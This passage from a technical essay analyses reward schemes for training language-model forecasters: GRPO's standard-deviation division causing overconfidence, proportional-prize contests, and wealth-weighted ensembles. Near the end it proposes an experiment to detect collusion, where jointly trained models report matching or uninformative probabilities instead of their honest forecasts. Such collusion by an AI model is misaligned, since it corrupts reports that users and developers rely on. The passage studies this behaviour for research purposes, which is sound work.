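The last row is close to what developers already do. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes a common method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, which rewards each answer with its own score minus the average score of the model's other answers. This is exactly Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule, with the model's answers as the contestants. GRPO instead subtracts the average score of all the answers, including the one being rewarded. Ye and colleagues prove that with *G* answers, this difference only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/*G*.

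An outside rival doesn't improve such a method. If every answer in a group faces the same rival forecast, the competitive rule lowers all their scores, and therefore the group's average, by the same amount. Each answer's difference from the average stays the same, so every update is identical to the one from solo scoring, even before averaging over many questions. If each answer faces a different rival forecast, the comparison within the group becomes noisier.

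This result requires that forecasts cannot influence events and that the rival forecasts without seeing the model's answer. If forecasts can influence events, the model's answer affects *y* and the rival's score no longer cancels, which is why competition changed the models in Hudson's small simulation. If a developer trains two models on the sum of their competitive rewards, the models learn nothing, because the sum is always zero.

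### Dividing by the group's spread

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation so that easy and hard questions have a similar influence on training. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division can make forecasts badly overconfident.

In their first experiment, 10,000 synthetic questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". They used log scores to train a very simple model to state a probability for each category. With the division, the model gave the highest available probability to every category above 50% and the lowest to every category below 50%. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without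 it. The division barely changed accuracy in either experiment.

Suppose, for example, that an event has a 0.9 chance and the model gives two answers, 0.88 and 0.92. If the event happens, 0.92 has the better Brier reward by 0.008. If it doesn't, 0.88 has the better reward by 0.072. The second difference is nine times as large but occurs one-ninth as often, so the two answers earn the same reward on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two rewards makes the differences the same size. The higher answer still gets the better reward nine times out of ten, so training keeps raising the forecast.

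The division in effect turns a proper score into a winner-take-all contest between the model's own answers. The same happens with any smooth proper score when the answers are close together. If the event's chance is *p*, the average push on the forecast is proportional to 2*p* − 1 whatever the model currently forecasts, so it doesn't stop when the forecast reaches *p*. This is consistent with the extreme forecasts in the synthetic experiment.

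Full-size forecasting models show the same effect. In the 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts from the model trained with standard GRPO were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% from the model trained without the division. However, the second model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier and log scores of their model, whichever they used as the reward. They also prove that with more than two outcomes, the division can flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes, although in their runs it made the forecasts too extreme.

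Levy also divided by the standard deviation, and added a note to the thesis in October 2026 saying that this weakened its outcome-based results. The division may explain why training on random outcomes did worse than rewarding only the format. It is less likely to explain why the models answered 50% to everything, since it usually pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

### Training on a proportional prize

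With the competitive rule, the rival's forecast enters only through a subtraction. In a proportional-prize contest it also determines how much the model gains by changing its own forecast. If the model puts *x* on an event that happens and its rival puts *z*, a small increase in *x* raises the model's share of the prize at the rate

*z*/(*x* + *z*)².

Now suppose the rival is a detached copy of the model, whose forecast training treats as fixed. Then *z* equals *x*, and the rate is 1/(4*x*). The log score rises at the rate 1/*x*, four times as fast. The same ratio holds if the event doesn't happen, so when such events happen with frequency *p*, the expected push on the forecast is

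¼ × [*p*/*x* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*)].

This is exactly one quarter of the push from the log score. It is zero only when *x* equals *p*, so training against the copy moves the forecast towards the truth. The developer can make up for the smaller push by multiplying the reward by four. Unlike the log score, a share of the prize can never fall to minus infinity, which is a practical advantage. Developers who use the log score have to cap its penalty, and Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules did this by limiting forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999.

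#### A frozen rival

The same formula rewards exaggeration when the rival's forecasts differ from the model's. Suppose events of some type happen 90% of the time, the model already forecasts 0.9, and a frozen rival always forecasts 0.5. The upward push is 0.9 × 0.5/1.4² = 0.23 and the downward push is 0.1 × 0.5/0.6² = 0.14. Training therefore raises the forecast above 0.9, and the two pushes balance only when it reaches 1. A player who knew the rival's forecast would choose the same exaggeration.

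A frozen older copy of the model can cause a milder form of this problem. If the copy forecasts 0.8, training settles at a forecast of about 0.914. If the developer then replaces the copy with the newly trained model, the next round settles at about 0.9005. Frequent replacement therefore removes most of the exaggeration.

A developer who wants the proportional prize to act like the log score has to give both copies of the model the same evidence. Otherwise, two copies of a searching agent may read different articles about the same question and reach different probabilities. Training can then lead to the exaggerated equilibrium described earlier for two models with separate data.

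#### Probabilities written as text

The one-quarter result describes a small change in a number, but a language model writes its forecast as text, and training can only make some written numbers more likely than others. The model may write different numbers when it answers the same question twice. If those numbers are close together, the differences between their shares of the prize are still about one quarter of the differences between their log scores. This is a first-order approximation, so it fails when the numbers are far apart.

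For example, suppose an event has a 0.9 chance, and the copy answers 0.82 half the time and 0.98 the other half. Its average forecast is correct, but the best answer against it is about 0.92. Under the log score, the best answer would still be 0.9. The distortion disappears if the model's answers converge during training, but some may remain if the developer stops early.

### Accumulated winnings as weights

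A contest can also select among models that are already trained. Suppose each model starts with some wealth, bets all of it across the outcomes in proportion to its forecast, and carries its winnings over to the next event. If model *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the total wealth and gave the actual outcome a probability of *x*ᵢ, its new share is

*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The old share acts as the prior probability that the model is the right one, and *x*ᵢ is the probability that model gave to the outcome. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that a market of such bettors learns in this way, and that its price is the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts. Luo and colleagues find a similar link to Bayes' rule for a version of the weighted-score mechanism in which honest models reinvest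 their payouts.

In the running example, models A and B start with equal wealth and forecast 0.9 and 0.5. After one event, each model's share of the wealth equals the share of the prize it would get in a proportional-prize contest. If they give these forecasts for ten independent events and six happen, A ends with 5% of the wealth and B with 95%. The contest correctly favours B, whose forecasts were closer to the 60% frequency.

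The combined forecast can't do much worse than the better model. The probability it assigns to a whole series of outcomes is the average of the probabilities that A and B assign to that series, so it is at least half of what the better model assigns. Its total log score is therefore at most ln 2, about 0.69, below the better model's, however many events there are. With *n* models that start with equal wealth, the limit is ln *n*.

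An organiser can get these weights without a contest by scoring each model alone and multiplying its starting weight by the exponential of its total log score.

The method has some weaknesses. A model that gives 0% to something that happens loses all its weight permanently. The method also treats related questions as separate evidence. If ten questions depend on the same election and all resolve "yes", A's share rises to 99.7%, although a single event justifies only 64%. Over time the weight goes to the best individual model, even if a fixed mixture of several would forecast better.

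Developers who keep updating their models may also want old results to count for less. The Kelly paper offers a way to do this, which is to have bettors stake only a fraction of the usual Kelly bet. They then bet as if the probability were between their own estimate and the market's, and the market price gives more weight to recent events.

### An experiment to compare the rewards

Results from separate papers can't show whether contests train better forecasters, because the models, questions and budgets all differ. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight papers on agents reported what the agents cost to run. Partly for this reason, the survey doesn't rank systems across papers.

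Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules while keeping the starting model, questions, number of training steps and number of answers per question the same. A direct test could extend that comparison to the rewards in the table, which also lists the result the derivations imply for each.

| Reward | Rival | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Brier or log score | None | The standards for comparison |
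| Competitive rule | One fixed forecast per question | Identical to solo training with the same score |
| Proportional prize | Detached copy with the same evidence | Close to the log score |
| Proportional prize | Detached copy with different evidence | Exaggeration |
| Proportional prize | Frozen model with other views | Exaggeration where the two disagree |
| Winner-take-all | Detached copy with the same evidence | Forecasts near 0 or 1 |

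None of the runs should divide by the group's standard deviation, since this could hide the differences between rewards. The prompts should be identical and shouldn't mention rivals, so that only the reward changes. A separate set of runs could add a description of the contest to the prompt. Each reward needs several runs with different random seeds.

The experimenters should also limit the total text that the models generate. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison, one reward led to about seven times as much text as another, so the models didn't have equal computing budgets. A contest also needs extra computation to generate the rival's forecasts, so the solo runs should get the same extra amount.

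#### What to measure

The experimenters would measure calibration and sharpness (how far the forecasts move from the base rate) on held-out questions. Using about 5,000 questions would reduce the ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets by chance to around 0.013. Some questions should have known probabilities, such as questions about draws from a described urn, so that the experimenters can check directly whether the model exaggerates. If the models search for articles, the experimenters could swap those articles between models, as Ye and colleagues did, to see whether a contest improved the models' research or only their stated probabilities.

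A simple correction after training might improve forecasts as much as a contest does. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to adjust other models' forecasts, using past outcomes and human forecasts. The adjusted forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those of models trained specifically to forecast. The experimenters could fit the same kind of corrector to every model in the comparison. If the contest-trained model then lost its advantage, it would have learned only to rescale its probabilities from the contest.

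To look for collusion, researchers would train some pairs of models together, with separate rewards in some runs and pooled rewards in others. Each model would then forecast the same questions from the same evidence, alone and against several different rivals. A forecast that changes with the rival isn't an honest report of the evidence. If the models were scored separately and their scores pooled, collusion would appear as two models with different evidence reporting nearly the same probability. If they competed for a fixed prize, both might report 0.5 on questions they answer confidently when alone.

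A first version would take fairly little compute. Levy trained models with up to 7 billion parameters in two to three hours on one high-end graphics processor, although with only 512 questions. The most informative experiment would compare the log score with the proportional prize against a detached copy with the same evidence. By the derivations, both should produce nearly the same forecasts, so a consistent advantage for the prize on held-out questions would be evidence that competition adds something the derivations leave out.
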